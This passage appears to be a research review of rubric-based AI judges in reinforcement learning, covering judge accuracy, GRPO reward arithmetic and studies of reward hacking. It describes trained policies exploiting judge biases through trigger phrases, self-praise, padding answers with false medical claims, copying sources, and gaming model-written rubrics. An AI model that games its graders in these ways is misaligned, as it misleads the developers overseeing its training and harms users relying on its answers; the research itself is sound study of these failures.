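An earlier, less accurate version of the programs agreed with people about 85% of the time on the same 120 tasks, compared with 79% for the AI judge. To improve the programs, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easier tasks and looked for cases where the program and an AI judge disagreed. They traced 76 of these cases to mistakes in the programs and repaired 68.

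One of the mistakes was in the checks for darktable, a photo application. The program looked for tags in a database file where darktable no longer stores them, so it failed four criteria that the AI judge had correctly marked as met. After the repair, Wei and colleagues reran the program on the same saved state, and it passed all four. An AI judge can thus help find bugs in a program even if it is less accurate than the finished program.

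### Grading code without running it

Running a software project's tests requires setting up a working environment for that project. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tried to avoid this by grading code changes, or patches, without running them. An agent first explores the project's files and writes a rubric. The criteria cover whether the edits do what was requested, change only what is needed, and avoid shortcuts such as weakening the tests, and whether the code should run correctly. A judge then scores each patch by the weighted share of criteria it meets, with weights from 1 to 3.

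Raghavendra and colleagues had two models write 16 patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They used several methods to choose one patch per problem, then ran the official tests on the chosen patches. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Running new tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
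| A judge's opinion, without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| A judge with the agent's rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Using the official tests to choose | 51.4% | 65.6% |

These results come from the official tests, so they don't depend on the judge's opinion of its own choices. Choosing with the rubrics achieved more than half of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Exploring the project helped, since using rubrics that the same model wrote from the problem description alone lowered the share of problems solved by 4.0 and 1.4 percentage points. Combining the rubrics with the agent's tests worked better than either alone.

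Some patches passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because an object it needed was missing. The patch stopped the crash by returning an empty box whenever the object was missing, instead of supplying the object. In a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric failures for such patches as useful, mostly because the patch missed the underlying cause or an unusual input. It classified the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because the rubric demanded one particular fix.

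In *Agentic Rubrics*, a shorter account of the work, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) write that when the rubrics disagree with the tests, "they're often right". The 54% is weak support for this, because GPT-5 was also the judge that applied the rubrics. The human-written patches all pass the official tests, but they scored 0.82 on average under the rubrics. They often lost points because the rubric was too specific about where to make the edits. This matters less for choosing among 16 patches than for training, where the policy could learn to satisfy unnecessary demands. Raghavendra and colleagues haven't tested the scores as a reward.

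### What state can't settle

#### Steps that leave no record

Sanayei and colleagues classified 411 of their 2,586 criteria as being about process, such as whether the agent looked something up or did things in the right order. The final state often contains no sign of these steps. To test how well judges detect such problems, they made 637 pairs of runs, each with a faulty version and a clean one. For one of the 13 kinds of fault, they deleted from the trace the action that had produced a result but kept the result. The two versions then have identical states, so a judge can't tell them apart by inspecting the files.

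| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms on clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf without the trace | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the trace | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

Without the trace, Gandalf did little better than guessing. Sauron did better than Gandalf even when both had the trace, partly because it compared the trace with the state, which detects writes that appear to succeed in the trace but never reach the database. The researchers planted all these faults, so the results don't show how well Sauron would perform against a policy that had learned to deceive it.

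The trace can have gaps too. Suppose a rubric requires the assistant to consider two savings plans before recommending one. If the assistant does this without calling a tool or writing anything down, neither the state nor the trace will show that it did.

#### Quality

Dücker and colleagues sorted the banking criteria by the kind of check each requires. The next table compares the error rates of Gandalf, which could open the files, with those of Autorubric, which could read only the trace.

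| What the judge has to check | Gandalf | Autorubric |
|---|---|---|
| A figure matches the task or source data | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Required sections and files are present | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| A calculation is correct | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| The accounting follows convention | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Values agree across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Visual presentation and style | 16.1% | 17.0% |

Gandalf's advantage is largest on calculations and accounting. On visual style it is less than one percentage point, although Gandalf could open the finished slides and spreadsheets. A presentation file records every font and color, which is enough to check them against a company's style guide, but someone still has to decide whether a slide looks crowded.

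Both judges also do badly at comparing values across files, but here the files contain the answer, and the judges fail to find it or misread it. Better search tools or a stronger model could fix those errors, but they wouldn't give questions of taste a factual answer.

#### The standard itself

Two judges can inspect the same files and apply different standards. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol inside Gandalf, F1 fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.849. But the new model wrongly accepted about 92 fewer criteria and wrongly rejected 155 more. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss that the second judge was much stricter.

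Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 of Sauron's remaining disagreements with the human graders and found that all but three were also about how to read a criterion, not about what the evidence showed. One criterion required a report to give a billing date of May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", which the human graders accepted but Sauron rejected because the year was missing. Another criterion required a report to state debt payments of $2,040. The report listed payments of $1,470 and $570. Sauron added them up and marked the criterion as met, but the human graders marked it as unmet.

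In cases like these, the receipt can be accurate and the verdict still open to dispute. The receipt shows what the judge relied on, but not whether the judge read the criterion correctly or whether the criterion was good. Even the receipt for the Amazon total proves only that the two figures differ. If the user had wanted gifts left out of the household budget, $1,147 might have been the right total, and a rubric that required the full $1,832.48 would have penalised a correct report.

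## How training exploits the judge's mistakes

Before training any policy, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges get a criterion wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, and seven candidate judges graded the answers against rubrics from RubricHub. They compared each verdict with the majority verdict of their reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table covers five of the judges, including the best and the worst. Its percentages are shares of all verdicts.

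| Judge | Medical: agrees with panel | Medical: credits what the panel rejects | Science: agrees with panel | Science: credits what the panel rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

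The weaker judges mostly err by giving too much credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly ever rejected a criterion that the panel accepted, but it gave credit that the panel refused in more than a third of its medical verdicts. RubricHub has 30 or more criteria per medical question, so even GPT-OSS-120B would disagree with the panel on at least two criteria per answer, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used for training, would disagree on about five.

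Judging an agent's work is harder because there is more to read. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each pairing one piece of work with one criterion. The work was either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens, or the log of a coding session, averaging about 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers rechecked the rest. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, so guessing scores 50.

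| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges come close to human accuracy on both kinds of work, but no single model is best at both. GPT-OSS-120B, which is nearly the top candidate in the first table, scores almost 12 points lower on coding sessions than on reports.

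In one case, an assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys or mention the rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but gave the rule as its reason. A judge checking whether the assistant had kept its instructions private marked the criterion as met, apparently because the assistant was right to refuse.

These scores probably overstate how well the judges perform, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depend on taste or combine several independent conditions. Rubrics used for training contain many criteria of both kinds.

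A developer also can't tell from a judge's accuracy on a fixed test whether it will be useful in training. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) rewarded a medical question-answering policy using four checkers, models that decide whether the retrieved evidence supports a claim. Whether a checker gave a usable training signal depended on how its verdicts were spread during training, and its accuracy on held-out examples wasn't enough to predict this. One likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same score, even if every verdict is correct.

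### How one wrong verdict becomes a lesson

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the bicarbonate question. Each recommends the right dose, avoids the overdose, leaves out the base deficit, and names the formula without showing the multiplication. Under the shortened rubric, each deserves 9/14. The judge wrongly credits one answer with showing the calculation and gives it 12/14.

| | Reward deserved | Reward given | Reward minus mean |
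|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the wrong verdict | 0.64 | 0.86 | +0.16 |
| Each of the other three | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.05 |

If the judge's verdicts had been correct, the four answers would have tied and GRPO would not have trained on the question. Because of the mistake, GRPO makes one answer more likely and the other three less likely, although all four are equally good.

GRPO then divides the differences by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. A gap of any size would give the same advantages, so a wrong verdict on an optional criterion does as much damage here as a wrong verdict on the dose.

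When the judge scores an answer too high, the update strengthens everything in that answer, including its opening phrase, headings and tone. Updates from mistakes that favor answers with different openings and tones mostly push the policy in unrelated directions, but if the mistakes keep favoring the same tone, the updates add up and move the policy toward it.

### Random and systematic errors

A judge's error is random if it is equally likely for all answers of the same quality, whatever else they contain. Suppose some of the policy's answers show the multiplication and deserve 12/14, while others omit it and deserve 9/14. If the judge gets that criterion wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the multiplication is shown, the complete answers average 11.4/14 and the incomplete ones 9.6/14. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8 but still favors the complete answers, so the policy should still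 learn to show the multiplication, though it will probably take longer.

In general, if a grader credits undeserving work with probability *p* and rejects deserving work with probability *q*, the average gap shrinks by the factor

1 − *p* − *q*,

which is 0.6 in the example. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns the opposite of what the developer wants.

Policies can learn despite a surprising amount of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the math training questions, which makes the factor only 0.2. The policy's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers reversed just 30%, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a policy will improve.

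The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, another study reversed the rewards for up to 15% of groups in a programming task, and performance fell by no more than 2 points. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that reversing a whole group changes nothing if its answers are tied, whereas reversing one answer breaks the tie and trains the model on a false difference, as in the bicarbonate example. Judges grade individual answers, so their random errors resemble the more harmful kind.

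An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer. If the judge always counts naming the formula as showing the calculation, the policy has no incentive to write out the multiplication. If the judge also rewards a confident tone, confident answers gain an unearned advantage in every group where tone varies. Collecting more groups only reinforces the confident tone.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the grader for simple arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", the trained policy got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the policy reached only 64.3% accuracy. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked the product of how much extra reward the trigger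 brought and how often the policy produced it before training.

Such triggers can arise in AI judges without anyone planting them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the judge tended to accept answers that opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge marked as correct.

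Errors can also be consistent without spreading from one problem to the next. Zhang's weak programming tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, yet the policy trained on them ended up only 0.2 points behind. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests usually earns no reward on the next problem, whereas a judge's blind spot can affect many more problems. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), training can turn a difference of degree in the judge's verdicts into a rule that the policy follows. When judges share a doubt, the policy trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and combining the judges into a jury doesn't prevent this.

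The main reason to expect more trouble from judges than from test suites is that the same exploit may work across many tasks. Tests are normally specific to a task, so a policy has to find a new gap each time. A judge reads language, so a phrase that misleads it in an answer about sodium bicarbonate may work just as well in an answer about a sprained ankle.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

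Mahmoud and colleagues looked for exploitation that is harder to notice than collapsing into two words, using ordinary rubrics and judges with no planted errors. They ran GRPO four times on a 7-billion-parameter policy, twice with about 12,500 medical questions and twice with about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The strong judge costs substantially more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

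Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. The training judge and the panel then graded those answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

#### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mix real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge has just started to credit, and ask what share of them the panel rejects. Let *w* be a criterion's weight. Let *N* be 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps ago, and let *U* be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

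Σ *w* · *N* · *U* / Σ *w* · *N*.

Suppose the judge newly credits an answer with showing the calculation (weight 3) and interpreting the base deficit (weight 2). If all three panel members find no calculation but at least one accepts the interpretation, the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
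| Medical, strong judge | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for things that no member of the panel could find in the answer. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

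The rise in the share of new credits that are undeserved is more informative than its starting level. Counting only new credits favours criteria on which the judge is inconsistent, and some of those switch from unmet to met without the policy having learned anything. The share can rise because undeserved credits become more common or because deserved ones become rarer. The panel's scores levelled off in the weak-judge runs, so a drop in deserved credits probably contributed. Either way, the developer is paying for training steps that mostly reinforce the judge's mistakes.

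#### An outside test

HealthBench provided a check on the medical runs, using different rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.3190 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The drop erased a quarter of the policy's gain, which puts the starting score at about 0.23. So after 450 steps with a poor judge, the policy was still better than at the start, but worse than if training had stopped at step 200. A fall of 0.015 in a single run would be weak evidence alone. It is more convincing because the HealthBench score peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores, while the training judge's own scores showed no sign of a problem.

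#### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected the 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below illustrate each group using the bicarbonate question.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The answer recommends 150 milliequivalents but never mentions the four hours |
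| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer gives 780 and the judge assumes that it showed the calculation |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The answer discusses acidic blood in general and gets credit for interpreting this patient's base deficit |

In most of the first-row cases, the criterion requires two things and the answer supplies only one. Explicitly instructing the judge to require every part did not prevent these errors. Peng and colleagues excluded criteria with several independent conditions from their benchmark, which is a good reason not to treat their 94.7 as a forecast of accuracy in training.

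The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The policy produced more and more text of the kind that judges already tended to over-credit, apparently without having to invent any elaborate deception. The similar proportions may partly reflect how one family of models describes errors, because GPT-5.4 was also on the panel and a smaller version of it sorted the descriptions into groups.

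#### How far to trust the panel

The panel's members are models too, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel against medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The researchers scored each judge with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
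| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The strong training judge is about as good, when measured against experts, as the panel meant to catch its mistakes. This makes the exploitation rates of 15 to 28% in the strong-judge runs hard to interpret. Some of the credits counted as exploitation were surely undeserved, but in other cases the panel may have been wrong or the criterion may have been open to two readings. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because a credit counts as undeserved only if all three panel members reject it. But the rates are a lower bound only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, and Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent ones gives reason to doubt that.

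The result for the weak judge is better supported. GPT-4o-mini is also less accurate by the experts' standard, and the panel was the same at the start and end of training, so a constant rate of panel error can't explain a 26-point increase. But the experts labelled answers written by GPT-4 models, which may not resemble what a policy writes after hundreds of steps of training against a judge. Each configuration also ran only once, so nobody knows how much the curves would vary between runs.

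### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't be sure which bias the policy is exploiting or when the exploitation started. Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL that makes both visible by adding a known bias to the judge. One model grades the answer against the rubric. A second model checks only whether the answer has a particular feature, and if it does, the answer gets a bonus of 0.5. The researchers train the policy on the total but track the two parts separately.

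Wang and colleagues tried four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, a specific layout, and praise for the answer itself. Each was the target in two runs, one on instruction-following tasks and one on HealthBench questions. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model. They dated the start of exploitation to the step where the bonus had noticeably inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They did this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

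| Tasks | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | Never |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
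| HealthBench | Layout | – | Never |

#### What made a bias easy to find

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with successful answers. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is about 0.53.

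The policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner. A phrase that often occurs in good answers becomes more common whenever training reinforces those answers, so the policy soon produces it often enough to learn that the phrase itself raises the reward. Self-praise occurred mostly in poor answers, so the ordinary reward discouraged it for a long time.

The order fits perfectly within each set of tasks, but each set has only three features, so two perfect orderings would happen by chance one time in 36. When Wang and colleagues varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0, larger bonuses led to earlier exploitation, but features with lower ratios still took longer.

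How often a policy produces the feature that a judge wrongly rewards also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited blessings on instruction tasks or the layout on medical questions because it almost never produced them there. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the damage depended on how often the policy initially produced the trigger. Even a judge's worst weakness can therefore be harmless to a policy whose usual style rarely triggers it, though it could ruin another policy.

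Once exploitation had begun, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every case but one. The exception was the layout, which was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked for it directly, the model produced it in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for the other three features. A stronger policy would presumably have produced it more reliably.

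#### What the bias cost

The trained policies then took tests that gave no bonus, including the program-checked IFBench.

| Training | IFBench, after training on instructions | HealthBench, after training on its questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | No exploitation |
| Bonus for blessings | No exploitation | 43.2 |
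| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every policy that exploited a bias did worse than it would have with ordinary training. On HealthBench, two of the three policies still finished slightly above the untrained model, like Mahmoud and colleagues' policy under the weak judge. Self-praise did the most harm in both columns, even though the policies learned it last. Its low odds ratio may explain this. If self-praise mostly appears in poor answers, rewarding it also rewards whatever made those answers poor.

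A test graded by an AI judge could have hidden the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the policy trained without any bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first policy's new habits happened to suit the test's judge.

The biases planted in CHERRL are cruder than natural ones. The bonus for a blessing was worth about as much as a passable answer, since an ordinary score above 0.5 counted as success at the task. Judges normally have many smaller, overlapping biases, and a policy may exploit several at once without any one becoming obvious. CHERRL is therefore better evidence about the order in which a policy finds biases than about how much harm a typical judge does.

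### Copying the source instead of answering

A policy can also satisfy a judge's criteria without answering the question. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained policies for retrieval-augmented generation, where the model answers a question using relevant documents it is given. Judges of these systems often rate faithfulness, meaning whether the documents support the answer's claims. These ratings are attractive as rewards because they don't require an answer key.

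The trained policies learned to copy the documents. A copied passage is faithful to its source but may not contain an answer. Nagori checked this on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, and counted only answers that the policy gave in its own words. Accuracy averaged 0.21 for the policies trained with the standard trainer, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. The questions call for yes, no or maybe, so 0.21 is worse than guessing. Many of the outputs evidently reached no conclusion. Across 12 retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74.

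The harm depended on where the copying appeared in the response. If the policy stated its answer first and then copied, the answer was usually still right, and the reader only had extra text to read. Some policies also learned to repeat the question, which did not reduce accuracy.

Nagori also tested a cleaning step and a penalty for bad formatting, separately and together. Developers often use such a penalty against this sort of gaming. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.99.

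Average scores from a judge might not have revealed the problem either. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used judge-based measure, returned no score for 28 to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% for the untrained model. The average would have covered only the scored answers, which may not have been representative.

To save money, Nagori based the reward in this experiment on simple measures of word overlap that stand in for the judges' criteria, rather than on an AI judge's scores. Such measures are especially easy to satisfy by copying. An AI judge might have marked down a pasted abstract, but if its only criterion were whether the documents support the text, it would be right to give the abstract full marks.

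## How training exploits what the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge would still give a pasted abstract full marks for faithfulness. The fault is in the rubric, which has no criterion for answering the question. Long rubrics can have this fault too, because a policy loses no reward for a flaw that no criterion covers.

Suppose someone adds two criteria to the shortened bicarbonate rubric, and a judge that never makes mistakes grades two answers. The short answer recommends the right dose, shows the calculation and interprets the base deficit. The padded answer contains all of that, but also names kidney failure, severe diarrhea, diabetic ketoacidosis and vomiting as causes of metabolic acidosis, and recommends checking the patient's potassium because bicarbonate will raise it.

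| Criterion | Weight | Points for the short answer | Points for the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says that the patient can have all 780 at once | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names three causes of metabolic acidosis | 2 | 0 | 2 |
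| Recommends checking potassium during treatment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward | | 14/18 = 0.78 | 18/18 = 1.00 |

The first three causes are true but irrelevant, since the question was about a dose. The fourth is false, because vomiting removes acid from the body, but it doesn't lower the score because the answer has already named three correct causes. The claim about potassium is also false, and it is dangerous because bicarbonate lowers potassium, so a doctor who expected a rise might withhold potassium that the patient needs. But the criterion only requires the answer to recommend checking potassium, which it does.

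GRPO would make the padded answer more likely, including its two false claims. A policy that can't reliably identify three causes earns the most reward by listing ten.

The rubric's writer could add a criterion with a weight of −4 for claiming that bicarbonate raises potassium. Both answers would then score 18/22, so the penalty would only cancel the advantage of padding, and it would cover only one of the many false claims a policy could make. A criterion like "contains no medical errors" covers them all, but the judge has to find the errors unaided, which is much harder than checking whether an answer names three causes. Choosing criteria that are easy to check therefore tends to leave more errors unpenalized.

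*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, measures rubric omissions separately from judging errors. Scientists criticise anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. Rubric coverage is the share of their criticisms that at least one criterion addresses. The benchmark also measures how often the automatic judge agrees with the scientist on the covered criticisms, which is the only one of the two measures that a better judge can raise. If a scientist makes ten criticisms, the rubric covers six, and the judge agrees on five of the six, coverage is 60% and agreement is 83%.

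### Opposite verdicts from the same judges

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for damage from incomplete rubrics in their medical run with the strong judge, where judging errors mattered less. The three models on their reference panel compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so a difference in judge capability can't explain the reversal.

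On 432 prompts, the panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric. In 304 of these, it chose the trained policy's answer with the rubric and the original model's answer without it.

The rubric-free judges saw each pair in both orders and rated every answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
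| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, which explains the conciseness rating but not the drop in correctness.

Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The science run with the strong judge came closest to parity, but its trained policy still won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

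The HealthBench gain under the strong judge may not reflect real improvement, because those scores come from rubrics too. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, it rated the trained policy 0.24 points lower overall than the original model and 0.42 points lower in factual correctness. The decline was much smaller than on the training topics, and the two judging methods contradicted each other less often, but I would still hesitate to call the policy better at medicine.

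### What the rubrics gave points for

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to their rubrics, which gave points mostly for including things. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which give credit for something the answer contains, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalize errors or other unwanted content, carried 8.6%. Criteria that fit neither group carried 1.1%.

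| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by the original model | Met by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Presence-based* | | | |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
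| *Absence-based* | | | |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Overall, the answers met 42.5% of presence-based criteria after training, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of absence-based criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety warnings, probably because advice to see a doctor fits at the end of almost any medical answer. The policy met these criteria more than twice as often after training, yet the rubric-free judges rated its answers slightly less safe.

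One row doesn't fit the explanation well. After training, the policy met the criteria against errors slightly more often, although its rating for factual correctness fell. Judges may overlook errors when they grade about 26 criteria at once, or there may be too few criteria against errors to show much.

Physicians' rubrics also favor presence-based criteria, though less strongly. In HealthBench, these criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence-based ones carry 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues think this better balance may be why the problem was milder there. The balance could explain why judging with and without the rubric agreed more often on HealthBench, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because those judges never saw HealthBench's rubrics and the policy hadn't trained on them.

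#### From correlation to cause

The evidence that presence-based criteria caused the decline is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt only with itself at different points in training. Let *x* be a measurement for prompt *i* at checkpoint *t*, such as the length of the answer. They subtracted the prompt's average over all checkpoints,

*x̃*ᵢₜ = *x*ᵢₜ − *x̄*ᵢ,

and then looked for measurements that rose and fell together. This step is important because difficult prompts have both lower rubric scores and more false claims. Pooling all the prompts would make high rubric scores look harmless or even beneficial for accuracy.

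Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the rubric score (−0.01). So the policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims. A long answer with four errors may still be worse for a patient than a short one with two.

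Both trends could be effects of training that happened at the same time. A proper test would train several policies on the same prompts and vary only the balance of the criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step. In the RubricHub experiments, removing negative criteria raised the HealthBench score, so adding penalties isn't guaranteed to help. But HealthBench mostly gives points for inclusion, so its scores would not readily show the harm.

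The rubric-free verdict is also limited because it comes from AI models. They were instructed to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it describes the failure under investigation, which makes the result less surprising. Some patients might prefer the longer answers. A comparison by doctors who didn't know the source of each set of answers would be much stronger evidence.

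### Rubrics that models write

A model writing a rubric can produce a wrong criterion when a fact is missing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied documents can't answer. One question requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that they don't support such a number.

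Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this question that gives full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials exist. The rubric also gives points for expressing no uncertainty. The judge followed the rubric correctly when it gave 100 out of 100 to an answer that confidently stated 0.0% and 36 to the honest answer.

The benchmark has 169 such questions, and each comes with a certificate that lists what an honest answer must and must not claim. The test has four steps:

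1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the certificate.

A rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest answer. Across 150 questions and 11 rubric-writing models, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

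Qin and colleagues also selected 45 questions on which earlier rubrics had often failed. On these questions, exploitation rates ranged from 36% to 98%, but rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited. This shows that a rubric can protect against these answers if its writer knows the trap. The result is weaker evidence about how to find the trap, because the check in step 4 relied on the same certificates. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, although the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

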